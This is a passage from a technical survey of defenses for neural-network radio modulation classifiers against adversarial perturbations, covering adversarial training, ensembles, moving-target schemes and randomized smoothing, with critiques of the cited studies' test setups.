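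min<sub>θ</sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>‖r<sub>i</sub>‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(x<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>; θ).

This is called a min-max objective. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst perturbation r<sub>i</sub> within the limit ε, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If ε is zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, proposed this defense for modulation classifiers. One training step works as follows:

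1. Take a signal x with its true label y.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute a perturbation r within the limit, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).
3. Run the network on x + r and compute the loss for the true label y.
4. Hold the perturbed signal fixed and adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

Many defenders also train on the unperturbed signal, usually with equal weight, so that the network does not lose too much accuracy when there is no attack.

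When ‖r‖₂ is limited to ε, the linear estimate of the highest loss near a signal is L(x, y) + ε‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training to reduce this sum also shrinks g, so any small perturbation does less harm. Adding random noise instead would take less computation, but the noise seldom points along g, so it prepares the network for a much weaker attack.

Step 2 only approximates the maximum, because FGSM and PGD may not find the worst perturbation. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and a better search may still find a perturbation that fools the model.

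### Computation, power and noise

The weights change at every training step, so the defender has to compute new perturbations each time. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each attack step adds one more of each. Training with FGSM therefore takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and training with seven-step PGD takes about eight times as much.

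The defender must also choose a power limit for the perturbations used in training. If the limit is too low, the network learns little from them, but if it is too high, the network may learn to ignore details it needs to tell similar modulations apart.

The noise level also affects adversarial training. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −20 dB, the perturbation is 2 dB weaker than the noise if the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 18 dB, and 30 dB weaker if the SNR is −10 dB. The network therefore learns little about attacks from very noisy examples. These examples also lower the average accuracy with or without an attack, so averages over all SNRs are not comparable with results for clear signals.

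### What SafeAMC gained and lost

Maroto and colleagues first trained a version of VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a, using adversarial examples generated with seven steps of PGD at a PSR of −20 dB. They tested it against white-box attacks, computed on the defended network itself with 20 PGD steps at the same power.

Without adversarial training, the network mostly mistook attacked signals for modulations with similar constellations. It classified BPSK as PAM4, which has four points on a line, and 16QAM as 64QAM. PAM4 signals were fairly resistant to the attack. Adversarial training made the network much more resistant overall but less accurate on unperturbed signals. Accuracy fell most for two pairs, 16QAM with 64QAM and wideband FM with a form of AM. Maroto and colleagues attribute the drop for the second pair to errors in the dataset.

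They then trained two networks on the 24 modulations of RML2018.01A. The table gives the networks' accuracy over all SNRs from −20 to 30 dB, with the perturbation added directly to the input. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Network | PSR in training | No attack | Attack at −25 dB | Attack at −20 dB | Attack at −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 | No perturbation | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
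| VT-CNN2 | −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2 | −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | No perturbation | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

The attack barely changes the defended ResNet's accuracy, but the defense lowers its accuracy without an attack by 24.7 points, leaving it slightly behind the simpler VT-CNN2. Training at −15 dB did not help the ResNet even against attacks of that power. Maroto and colleagues suggest that a complex network overfits when the training perturbations are strong, and recommend tuning their power like any other training setting.

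Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. At −20 dB, it raised VT-CNN2's accuracy by 20.0 points under attack and lowered it by 8.0 points on unperturbed signals. If all errors are equally harmful, the defense is beneficial when more than about 29% of signals are perturbed. For the ResNet, which gained 14.8 points under attack and lost 24.7 on unperturbed signals, the threshold is about 63%. Either defended network would therefore benefit an eavesdropper whose target perturbs every transmission, but not a spectrum monitor that is attacked once a month.

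In a second test, Maroto and colleagues added noise at an SNR of 20 dB after the perturbation, as if the attacker had to transmit the perturbation. Under the −20 dB attack, this noise raised the undefended ResNet's accuracy from 17.7% to 25.1%, but the defended ResNet's accuracy only from 32.5% to 32.8%. The benefit of adversarial training fell from 14.8 to 7.7 points because the noise had already removed part of the attack's effect. VT-CNN2 kept nearly all of its benefit from adversarial training.

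### Perturbations that move the symbols

A maximum likelihood classifier picks the modulation most likely to have produced the received samples, and it is the best possible classifier when the noise is perfectly known. If the only distortion is Gaussian noise, the most efficient way to make this classifier label a signal as BPSK is to move every symbol toward the nearest BPSK point. Maroto and colleagues tested whether the same perturbation works best on neural networks.

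In one study, researchers simulated 16 digital modulations at an SNR of 20 dB and trained one VT-CNN2 normally and another adversarially. They then used FGSM to compute perturbations that pushed signals toward BPSK at a PSR of −20 dB. The perturbations for the normally trained network moved the symbols in seemingly random directions. Those for the adversarially trained network moved a QPSK signal's symbols noticeably toward the two BPSK points. When the signal was already BPSK, they reduced the spread in its Q component, which should be nearly zero.

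Unlike the adversarially trained network, the ordinary network labeled the perturbed QPSK signal as BPSK, although its symbols had moved less. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to rely on the symbols' positions rather than on patterns that have little to do with modulation. The published constellation plots illustrate this change for only two signals and do not measure how consistent it is.

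### When 16QAM becomes 64QAM

If a robust network relies on symbol positions, an attacker can still fool it by moving the symbols far enough. Once the perturbation is strong enough, the signal is ambiguous, and no training can restore the correct answer. The geometry of the constellations gives an estimate of the power required.

When 16QAM and 64QAM are scaled to an average power of 1, the I and Q values of a 16QAM point are ±0.316 or ±0.949, and those of a 64QAM point are ±0.154, ±0.463, ±0.772 or ±1.080. Each 16QAM value lies between two 64QAM values, so every 16QAM point has four 64QAM points around it. The average squared distance between a 16QAM point and these neighbors is 0.048, so an attacker with a PSR of −13.2 dB can move every symbol to one of its four neighbors, chosen at random, and produce an ordinary 64QAM signal.

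Half that distance is enough to cause confusion. Suppose the attacker moves 16QAM symbols halfway to a random neighbor, and moves 64QAM symbols halfway to the 16QAM point they surround. Both signals then have symbols at the same midpoints, equally often. A classifier that has to choose between the two can only guess. Half the distance takes a quarter of the power, which is a PSR of

10 log₁₀(0.048/4) ≈ −19.2 dB.

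The same calculation gives about −14.2 dB for QPSK and 8PSK if the receiver doesn't know the carrier's phase, and −8.3 dB for BPSK and QPSK. These figures assume ideal, noise-free signals. Noise blurs the symbols further, so the confusion begins at lower perturbation power.

SafeAMC's limit of −20 dB is just below the figure for 16QAM and 64QAM, and its signals were noisy. After adversarial training, the network gave nearly all 16QAM and 64QAM signals the same label, even without an attack. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the perturbations had in effect changed the signals' true modulation, so the network was trained to give different labels to signals that looked the same. They propose a power limit that depends on the modulation and on which other modulations the classifier has to recognize.

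*Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (2022) trains the network to reproduce the probabilities that a maximum likelihood classifier would give for a perturbed signal, for instance 60% for 16QAM and 40% for 64QAM, instead of a single label. To compute these probabilities, the method treats the noise and the perturbation together as Gaussian noise with their combined energy. This approximation is convenient, but an attacker who deliberately moves symbols toward another constellation causes more confusion than noise of equal power. The new labels may prevent unnecessary loss of accuracy on clean signals, but they cannot recover information that the perturbation has destroyed.

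### Estimating the attack's power first

In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) tested adversarial training against attacks whose power differed from that used in training. They retrained VT-CNN2 on a mixture of clean signals and FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.005. The retrained network did better than the original against attacks with ε = 0.001 or 0.0025, but it could do worse than the original against much weaker attacks.

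Their solution has two steps. An LSTM first estimates the attacker's ε as 0, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005. The receiver then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that value. The LSTM chose correctly 72% of the time and was at most one value off 97% of the time. It sent 31% of clean signals to a classifier meant for perturbed ones, which helps explain why accuracy without an attack fell somewhat, mainly at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB.

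At high SNRs, the system was about 60% accurate at all three attack powers tested, while the original VT-CNN2 fell to about 10% at ε = 0.005. By Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler's conversion for this dataset, ε = 0.002 corresponds to a PSR of about −10 dB, so the three attack levels are about −16, −6.5 and −2 dB. A perturbation at −2 dB is strong enough that an attacker could move BPSK symbols to QPSK points.

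The attack was probably much weaker than its power suggests. The strongest attacker in the study has all the classifier's weights from before retraining, and the defender uses this same original network to compute the perturbations for retraining. The retrained networks are therefore tested on perturbations from the same source as those they trained on, and the attacker does not account for their new weights or the LSTM.

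Such perturbations may even help the defender. FGSM computes each one from the signal's correct label, so a network trained on enough of them could learn to recognize the label from the perturbation itself. Perturbations computed from the retrained weights would not reveal the label in the same way. The study did not test an attacker with those weights, so its 60% figure does not measure white-box robustness.

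A power estimate may also be needed partly because the training uses FGSM, which always moves every input value by the full ε. The network is trained on clean signals and signals at the limit, but nothing in between. PGD can produce any perturbation within the limit. Maroto and colleagues trained with PGD and computed new perturbations as the weights changed, and both of their networks did better against a weaker attack than against one at the training power.

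### Training on one attack and facing another

The two-step system gained only 8 percentage points of accuracy under DeepFool when trained with FGSM. When trained with DeepFool instead, it reached 57% accuracy under that attack at high SNRs.

In the 2026 conference paper *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification in Wireless Communication*, Hwang, Choi and Hwang found a similar gap. They trained a modified VT-CNN2 for five passes over a mixture of clean and FGSM-perturbed signals from RML2016.10a, then tested it with FGSM and two attacks not used in training. The last column, calculated from their results, compares the accuracy regained with the accuracy the original network lost under attack.

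| Test | Before adversarial training | After | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.02% | 51.48% | – |
| FGSM | 17.59% | 33.47% | 44% |
| DeepFool | 10.80% | 15.36% | 11% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 29.41% | 40.67% | 46% |

These averages include very noisy signals. At SNRs of 0 dB and above, accuracy was about 79% without an attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under FGSM from 31% to 51% at these SNRs.

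The good result under Carlini-Wagner probably overstates the model's robustness. With enough time and no power limit, this attack usually finds a working perturbation for nearly every signal. Here it did less damage than a single step of FGSM, so its 30 steps were probably too few, or the settings gave too little weight to misclassification.

The small gain under DeepFool may instead understate the benefit of adversarial training. DeepFool has no power limit, so it can bring accuracy close to zero even on a well-defended network. A defense can increase the power this takes, but the table would not show it even if adversarial training had doubled that power. Hwang and colleagues do not report the size of the perturbations or whether they computed the attacks on the original network or the retrained one.

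PGD is a better basis for adversarial training than FGSM, but in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, a PGD-trained network performed worse than a denoiser, most clearly on attack types absent from the network's training.

### Learning to adapt to new attacks

In *Adaptive Meta-learning-based Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*, Bamdad, Owfi and Afghah (2025) train a network to adjust to a new attack from a handful of examples. This is a form of meta-learning, which is training meant to make later learning fast.

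They treat each attack as a separate task and divide its signals into a support set and a query set. For each task, a copy of the network takes one or more training steps on the support set:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L<sub>support</sub>(θ).

The query set then shows how well the adjusted copy works, and the defender changes the original weights to improve that result:

θ ← θ − β ∇<sub>θ</sub> L<sub>query</sub>(θ′).

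After many tasks, θ should be a starting point from which a few steps are enough for any similar attack.

Bamdad and colleagues combined five attacks (FGSM, PGD, the momentum method, Carlini-Wagner, and Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation) with 11 surrogate networks to make 55 tasks. They used 50 for training and withheld five for testing. Each attack appears in 11 tasks, so the training set included at least six tasks with each attack. At most one surrogate network could have been entirely new in testing. The tests therefore measure how well the defense works against new combinations of attack and surrogate, not against an unfamiliar attack method.

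All the tests were black-box. The perturbations came from the surrogates, and no attacker used the defended network's gradients in training or testing. The training also departs from the min-max objective because its perturbations do not adapt as the defended network's weights change.

Within these limits, a meta-learned network needed two labeled examples of the new attack per modulation to reach the same accuracy on a withheld task as an ordinary adversarially trained network with 30. Adapting to the attack took about 0.4 seconds instead of 1.4. Training before deployment took longer, at 600 to 900 seconds depending on the version of meta-learning, compared with 418 for the ordinary network. Even with no examples of the new attack, the meta-learned networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one did with ten per modulation.

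Part of this advantage may come from more varied training rather than from meta-learning, since the ordinary network had trained on one attack and the meta-learned networks had seen 50 combinations. Training an ordinary network on all 50 would have made the comparison fairer.

### A new attack in a new channel

A deployed receiver also encounters channels that were absent from its training data. Maroto and colleagues expected adversarially trained networks to handle these channels better, because symbol positions remain meaningful in any channel, but they did not test this.

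In November 2025, Owfi and colleagues trained on RML2016.10a and tested on RML2018.01A, using seven modulations found in both. They kept the same division into 50 training tasks and five withheld ones. This test was also black-box, with perturbations from surrogate models trained on the 2018 data, so the surrogates had new weights even where their architectures were not new.

After deployment, they adjusted the network using domain adaptation. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a signal came from the old dataset or the new one. The classifier learns to produce features that prevent the discriminator from distinguishing the two datasets, while still labeling signals correctly. This training uses the many unlabeled signals that a receiver collects in its new surroundings. A few labeled signals, which could come from known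 pilot signals, help match each modulation in the old dataset to the same modulation in the new one.

The table converts the published error rates into accuracy under attack. Guessing among seven modulations would be 14.3% accurate.

| Training on the 2016 data | No adjustment | Ordinary fine-tuning | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 20.5% | 22.9% |
| Clean signals only | 20.4% | 36.2% | 43.9% |
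| Ordinary adversarial training | 34.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Meta-learning | 46.4% | 54.8% | 60.9% |

Only the first column of results shows how the network performs against an unseen attack. In the other two columns, the receiver had ten labeled signals per modulation from the new environment, and these signals already contained the new attack.

Adapting to the channel helped about as much as adversarial training. A network that had never trained on perturbed signals reached 43.9% accuracy with domain adaptation, slightly more than an adversarially trained network with ordinary fine-tuning. The study doesn't report accuracy on the new dataset without an attack, so it is impossible to tell how many of the remaining errors came from the perturbation and how many from the change of data. It also doesn't report the perturbations' power.

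### Removing the most harmful samples

In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) also adjust the network after an attack has begun, but they first discard the parts of the input where the attack does the most harm. They find these parts with Shapley values, which measure how much each part of the input contributes to the network's output. Salmi and Bogucka used the same measure to place backdoor triggers.

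A detection network first decides whether a signal carries a perturbation, and clean signals go straight to the original classifier. If there is an attack, the receiver uses 330 labeled signals perturbed by that attack to estimate how much each of the 128 IQ samples contributes to the score of the correct modulation. Some sample positions lower that score on average. The receiver removes the worst of these positions and fine-tunes the classifier on 2,000 perturbed signals shortened in the same way. It keeps the others because a position that misleads the classifier about one modulation may help it recognize another.

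Dong and colleagues tested this on RML2016.10a at SNRs above 7 dB, using FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random starting point. They fine-tuned each version of the defense on one attack, so the other three were new to it. Fine-tuning on PGD gave the best average over all four. For the three gradient attacks, perturbations were limited to 0.025 per entry in fine-tuning but reached 0.1 in the tests, which is 12 dB stronger. At that level, the defense raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points under FGSM, 34 under PGD and 51 under the basic iterative method.

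The labeled signals that determine which positions to remove have undergone the same attack as the signals to be classified, so the other three attacks are not really "unseen". Using 40 labeled signals instead of 330 made almost no difference at lower power but led to a drop of about 9 points at the highest power.

The attacks use the gradients of the original classifier, and the study describes none computed on the fine-tuned one. An attacker who knew which positions the receiver discards would put all the energy into the others. The published gains therefore apply to an attacker who fully knows the original classifier but doesn't adapt when the receiver changes it.

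### Robust training for small networks

Adversarial training works less well in networks small enough for battery-powered devices. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues adversarially trained a large transformer and one less than a third its size. Under PGD attacks at an SNR of 10 dB and a perturbation-to-noise ratio of −10 dB (a PSR of −20 dB), the large transformer was 63.1% accurate and the small one 50.8%.

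Their robust distillation uses the large network as a teacher. The small network trains on perturbed signals with their true labels, and a second term in its loss penalizes differences between its attention maps (the weights it assigns between pairs of signal patches) and the teacher's for the same signals. The small network thus learns which relations within the signal remain useful under attack. Earlier distillation methods passed on only the teacher's output scores.

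Training used three steps of PGD. The main tests were white-box, with PGD and the single-step fast gradient method (FGM) computed on the defended network itself. FGM was absent from training, but it follows the same gradient as PGD and is weaker, so accuracy under FGM is weak evidence of robustness to unseen attacks. At a PSR of −20 dB, the small network was 71.7% accurate under FGM and about 63% under PGD. Its accuracy under PGD matched the large teacher's and was about 26 points higher than that of a small network without a defense.

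The average length of the loss gradient fell from 0.066 in the undefended network to 0.039 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.015 with distillation, as the linear estimate predicts. A short gradient alone is weak evidence of robustness, because an extremely confident network also has a nearly flat loss, and an attacker can get around this by using the scores before softmax. Attacks that work on those scores, such as DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, would have been a useful check.

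Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues also used a dataset with fading channels and bursts of strong noise. Under PGD attacks, distillation was 19 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on signals with Rayleigh fading, and about 10 points more accurate on signals with Rician fading, where one direct path is stronger than the echoes. They trained and tested on signals from this dataset, so the figures show that the method can be trained for a fading channel, but not whether it still protects a classifier when the channel changes.

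### How much protection carries over

A change in power is the least harmful of the three mismatches, at least for networks trained with PGD. Against attacks 5 dB stronger than those in training, SafeAMC's ResNet lost only 4 points of accuracy, while VT-CNN2 lost about half of its remaining accuracy. Both were still much more accurate than their undefended versions. Once attacks are powerful enough to make modulations truly ambiguous, no choice of training perturbations will help.

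A change in attack type matters more, and how much depends on which attacks the defender trained on. Training on PGD also protects against FGSM and FGM, which are weaker forms of the same search. Based on the available accuracy figures, training on FGSM alone leaves a network nearly as vulnerable to DeepFool as before. Training on many attacks and surrogate models gives broader protection, but the only evidence for this comes from black-box tests with familiar attacks.

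Adversarial training's protection is least certain in a new channel. In Owfi and colleagues' test, ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy there from 20.4% to 34.0% without any adjustment, which is useful but too low for a working receiver. The perturbations in that test were generated on surrogate models, and none of these studies attacked a defended classifier in a new channel using its own weights, so the worst case has not been measured.

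## Ensembles and randomized smoothing

Adversarial training makes one network's answer harder to change. A receiver can also resist attacks by combining many answers. An ensemble passes each signal through several networks and takes a vote or averages their scores. Randomized smoothing passes many noisy copies of the signal through one network and picks the most frequent label.

### When a vote helps

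Suppose an attack makes each of five networks wrong on 20% of signals. A majority vote is then wrong on only about 6% of signals if the networks err independently, but still on 20% if they all err on the same signals. Voting can also increase the error rate. If the attack misleads each network on 60% of signals and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 68%.

The ensemble's members therefore have to fail on different perturbations. If their gradients are unrelated, an attacker who knows only one member will barely affect the rest, but one who knows them all can choose a perturbation that has some effect on each.

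### Networks for time and frequency

Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020), in *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, tried to make networks fail differently by giving them different inputs. One network received the usual 128 IQ samples, and another received their discrete Fourier transform, 128 complex numbers giving the strength and phase at each frequency. With no attack, convolutional networks were about 99% accurate with either input. The attacker knew everything about the IQ network but nothing about the frequency network. Under a fast gradient perturbation at the highest power tested, the frequency network was 53 percentage points more accurate than the IQ network.

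*A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Sahay, Brinton and Love, 2021), a longer study by the same researchers, tested transfer in both directions. Its attacker knew the target's architecture but not which of the two representations the target used, and computed the perturbation on a network trained on the other. The table shows some of the results for convolutional networks and for convolutional-recurrent networks, which add an LSTM after the convolutional layers. All signals had an SNR of 18 dB, so a PNR of 5 dB corresponds to a PSR of −13 dB.

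| Data and attack | Direction of transfer | Network type | Accuracy of the network attacked | Accuracy of the other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RML2016.10a, fast gradient, PNR 5 dB | Time to frequency | Convolutional | 39.14% | 89.50% |
| RML2016.10a, fast gradient, PNR 5 dB | Frequency to time | Convolutional-recurrent | 31.03% | 94.25% |
| RML2018.01A, fast gradient, PNR 10 dB | Time to frequency | Convolutional | 43.81% | 87.18% |
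| RML2018.01A, fast gradient, PNR 10 dB | Time to frequency | Convolutional-recurrent | 25.87% | 40.36% |
| RML2018.01A, basic iterative, PNR 5 dB | Frequency to time | Convolutional | 59.89% | 64.04% |
| RML2018.01A, basic iterative, PNR 5 dB | Frequency to time | Convolutional-recurrent | 57.53% | 90.85% |

The 89.50% and 94.25% accuracies are for single networks, not an ensemble. They come from an easy task with only four modulations, where guessing would be 25% accurate. Sahay and colleagues chose PAM4, QPSK and two forms of frequency-shift keying because both representations worked equally well on these modulations. The task leaves out 16QAM and 64QAM, the pair hardest for adversarially trained networks to tell apart.

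On the 2018 data, also with four modulations, changing the representation sometimes gave little protection. The convolutional network that used IQ samples was only 4 points more accurate than the frequency network for which the attacker had computed the perturbation. The Fourier transform evidently does not block perturbations, since it is a fixed linear operation that keeps all of their energy, up to a constant scale factor. Any protection must come from differences in what the two networks have learned, which vary with the data and architecture.

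### The Assorted Deep Ensemble

Sahay and colleagues combined such networks into the Assorted Deep Ensemble. Four of its eight members take IQ samples as input and four take spectra, and all are convolutional or convolutional-recurrent. Each starts from different random weights and trains on the full training set plus 30 noisy versions of every example. The ensemble averages the members' scores and outputs the label with the highest average.

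In the main tests, the attacker knew neither the architectures nor the representations and used VT-CNN2 as a surrogate. The next table gives accuracy on the four modulations from RML2016.10a under the basic iterative method at a PNR of 8 dB, or a PSR of −10 dB.

| Classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| VT-CNN2, the surrogate itself | 22.23% |
| Ordinary ensemble with one architecture and one representation | 25.94% |
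| One network trained with added noise | 47.86% |
| One network pretrained as an autoencoder | 65.33% |
| Assorted Deep Ensemble | 90.53% |

The ordinary ensemble gained less than 4 points over the surrogate, apparently because its members failed on the same perturbations. Variety among the members mattered more than the number of votes. However, the gap between the ordinary ensemble and the Assorted Deep Ensemble may be somewhat exaggerated. Under several Carlini-Wagner attacks, the ordinary ensemble and the noise-trained network had almost exactly the same accuracy as VT-CNN2, so they may have shared its architecture. If they did, the attacks would have transferred to them more easily than to the Assorted Deep Ensemble.

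The Carlini-Wagner results need care for another reason. The attack's κ parameter sets how confidently the surrogate should give the wrong label, and a higher κ should help the perturbation transfer. But when Sahay and colleagues raised κ from 0 to 50 for attacks on IQ samples, the surrogate's own accuracy rose from 16.53% to 94.13%. The optimization was evidently failing to find perturbations that met the stricter goal, so the ensemble's 99.25% accuracy at κ = 50 is weak evidence of robustness. The attacks on spectra are better evidence because they kept the surrogate's accuracy below 19% at every κ setting, while the ensemble's stayed above 98%.

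The ensemble did about as well as autoencoder pretraining on the 2018 data. None of the tests included a channel between attacker and receiver, and this omission favors the attacker.

### Attacking all the members at once

The attacker in these tests never used the gradient of the ensemble itself. Computing it is not difficult. Write the Fourier transform as a matrix F acting on the 256 input numbers, and let f<sub>i</sub> and g<sub>i</sub> be the scores that the IQ and frequency networks give to the correct modulation. The ensemble's score is

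p(x) = ⅛ [ f<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + f<sub>4</sub>(x) + g<sub>1</sub>(Fx) + … + g<sub>4</sub>(Fx) ],

and by the chain rule its gradient is

∇p(x) = ⅛ [ ∇f<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + ∇f<sub>4</sub>(x) + F<sup>T</sup>(∇g<sub>1</sub>(Fx) + … + ∇g<sub>4</sub>(Fx)) ].

An attacker who knows all eight networks can step against this gradient with projected gradient descent (PGD), using eight backward passes per step instead of one. Multiplying by F<sup>T</sup> converts a gradient with respect to the spectrum into one with respect to the IQ samples, so the attack also works when the networks take different representations as input.

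The ensemble could still force such an attacker to use more power. If the eight networks' gradients were equally long and unrelated, the attacker would need about eight times the power needed for one network, or 9 dB more, as with a broadcast to several receivers. The actual increase is probably smaller, because the networks share two architectures and two representations. Their gradients may fall into about four related groups, which would reduce the increase to 6 dB.

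Adaptive attacks, which are designed against the complete system including its defense, have defeated several combined defenses in image recognition. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied three such defenses and found working perturbations for every attacked image.

One of these defenses, feature squeezing, runs a network on an image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy. If the scores differ too much, it flags the image as attacked. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on handwritten digits against attackers unaware of the defense. He et al. included the smoothed copy when optimizing their perturbations and kept only those that gave similar scores on all three versions. On digits, evading the full system took perturbations 23% larger than misleading the network on the reduced-color copies alone. On small color photographs, evading the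 full system took smaller perturbations than misleading the network on the reduced-color copies alone.

A second defense combined a general classifier with specialists, each trained on some of the ten digits. The attacker minimized the summed losses of all the relevant networks, as an attacker would with the Assorted Deep Ensemble. For any target digit, the attacker had to make the general classifier and ten specialists output that digit. The perturbations were 81% longer than for a single network, which is about 5 dB more power. Eleven networks with unrelated gradients would have required over 10 dB more.

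He and colleagues also combined three separately developed attack detectors. Evading all three took perturbations 60% larger than those needed to mislead an undefended network, or about 4 dB more power. Perturbations made to evade one detector often evaded another too, up to 96% of the time.

*ATHENA* (2020) trains each ensemble member on differently transformed images and reports that two or three transformations are seldom enough to defend against every kind of attacker. The Assorted Deep Ensemble uses two representations. *CARE* (2024), a framework for testing security detectors, includes three attacks aimed at a whole ensemble.

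No published study seems to have attacked a radio ensemble through its combined gradient. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* notes that the deep ensemble defense was designed for a black-box attacker, and Sahay and colleagues describe their defense the same way. The nearest radio experiment is the broadcast attack by Kim and colleagues, which added the gradients of two receivers' classifiers. It counted as successful only if both classifiers were wrong, and it worked even though the receivers had different channels. An ensemble inside one receiver is an easier target in this respect, because all its members get the same signal.

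The Assorted Deep Ensemble's 90.53% therefore measures protection against an attacker whose surrogate model does not match the ensemble, not against one who trains a similar set of networks on both representations.

### Changing the model over time

A defender can also change networks before an attacker has learned enough about any of them. *Deep Learning Models as Moving Targets to Counter Modulation Classification Attacks* (Hoque and Rahbari, 2024) proposes such a moving-target defense, but it is designed to keep an eavesdropper from identifying a transmitter's modulation, not to protect a classifier from perturbed signals.

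The transmitter and its intended receiver share five small convolutional networks and five methods of computing perturbations. The transmitter uses one of the 25 combinations to perturb its symbols so they look like a different modulation. It sends the combination's number openly in the frame header so the receiver can remove the perturbation. It switches to another combination after a random number of frames, and a new pool of combinations replaces the old one after a certain period.

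In simulations with four modulations and Gaussian noise, the eavesdropper made four attempts to train a classifier on the perturbed signals. When the transmitter always used the same combination, the eavesdropper's accuracy in identifying the modulation reached 100% by the fourth attempt. When the transmitter kept switching, it stayed at about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

But the eavesdropper trained on signals from one combination at a time, and the transmitter always switched to another before the next test. With only 25 combinations in the pool, the eavesdropper could instead train one classifier on a mixture of all of them, or a separate classifier for each. The number in the header would help it sort the recordings. Hoque and Rahbari call the attacker's task cubic in time because they multiply the number of networks, the number of perturbation methods and the time needed to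 learn one combination. For this pool, the result is 25 times the work for a single combination. Whether that is enough protection depends on how often the transmitter replaces the pool, and the simulations did not test a replacement.

The same reasoning applies to a receiver that randomly chooses one of several neural networks to classify each signal. If the attacker knows the pool of networks but not which one is chosen, the expected score of the correct label is the average over all of them. This is the same p(x) as in an ensemble, and the same combined gradient lowers it. Random switching prevents the attacker from tailoring a perturbation to one network, but a perturbation that misleads most of the pool will still work most of the time. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020), which studies image classifiers, distinguishes attackers who know some of the networks from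 those who know all of them, and ensembles that stay fixed from those redrawn for every input. The 40% in the radio study was for an eavesdropper who had learned only part of the pool.

### A vote over noisy copies

The defenses described so far may fail against an attack that no one has tried yet, but randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that holds for every perturbation below a certain size, including those crafted by adaptive attacks.

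Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, with standard deviation σ in each real number, and returns the label that f gives most often. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, the method needs no change to f and no knowledge of how it works. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how large a perturbation the vote can tolerate. The argument for their formula goes as follows:

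1. Suppose f gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one-half. Let A be the set of all inputs to which f gives this label.
2. An attacker adds a perturbation r of length R. The noisy copies are now centered on x + r, and some that used to fall inside A may fall outside it.
3. The defender knows nothing about the shape of A except that it caught a share p of the original copies. The worst possible A would lose as many copies as possible when the center moves. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, it consists of the points that are most typical of the old center compared with the new one.
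4. Both clouds of copies have the same Gaussian shape, so this comparison depends only on a point's position along r. The worst A is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to r.
5. Along r, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For A to catch a share p of the copies, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.
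6. After the shift, the center is R closer to the boundary, and A catches a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) of the copies. This share stays above one-half as long as

R < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

No perturbation shorter than this limit, called the certified radius, can change the smoothed label. If the defender also has an upper limit q on the runner-up's share, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

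The true value of p is unknown, so the defender uses a lower confidence limit estimated from n copies. Even if all n copies get the same label, the limit at error probability α is only α<sup>1/n</sup>. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying image classifiers has taken up to 100,000 copies per image, which amounts to over 1,500 hours on graphics processors for a standard set of 50,000 images.

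More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes f less accurate and usually lowers p. The defender therefore cannot keep enlarging the radius by adding noise.

### Smoothing a modulation classifier

Kim and colleagues used the term "randomized smoothing" for two steps. In the first, they added noisy copies of each example to VT-CNN2's training data. At an SNR of 10 dB, noise with σ = 0.001 or 0.005 made the network more accurate at every perturbation power they tested. Noise with σ = 0.01 improved accuracy under strong perturbations but reduced it under weak ones. Training with more copies also helped but took longer. This step does not provide certified robustness, because the receiver still classifies each signal only once.

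In the second step, the receiver classified 20 noisy copies of each signal, with σ = 0.001, and took a vote. It gave a label only if a statistical test showed a clear majority at 95% confidence, and otherwise abstained. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two perturbed 64QAM signals. For one, the receiver classified 14 copies as 64QAM and 6 as 16QAM, so it abstained. For the other, which the attacker had made to look like 8PSK, it classified all 20 copies correctly.

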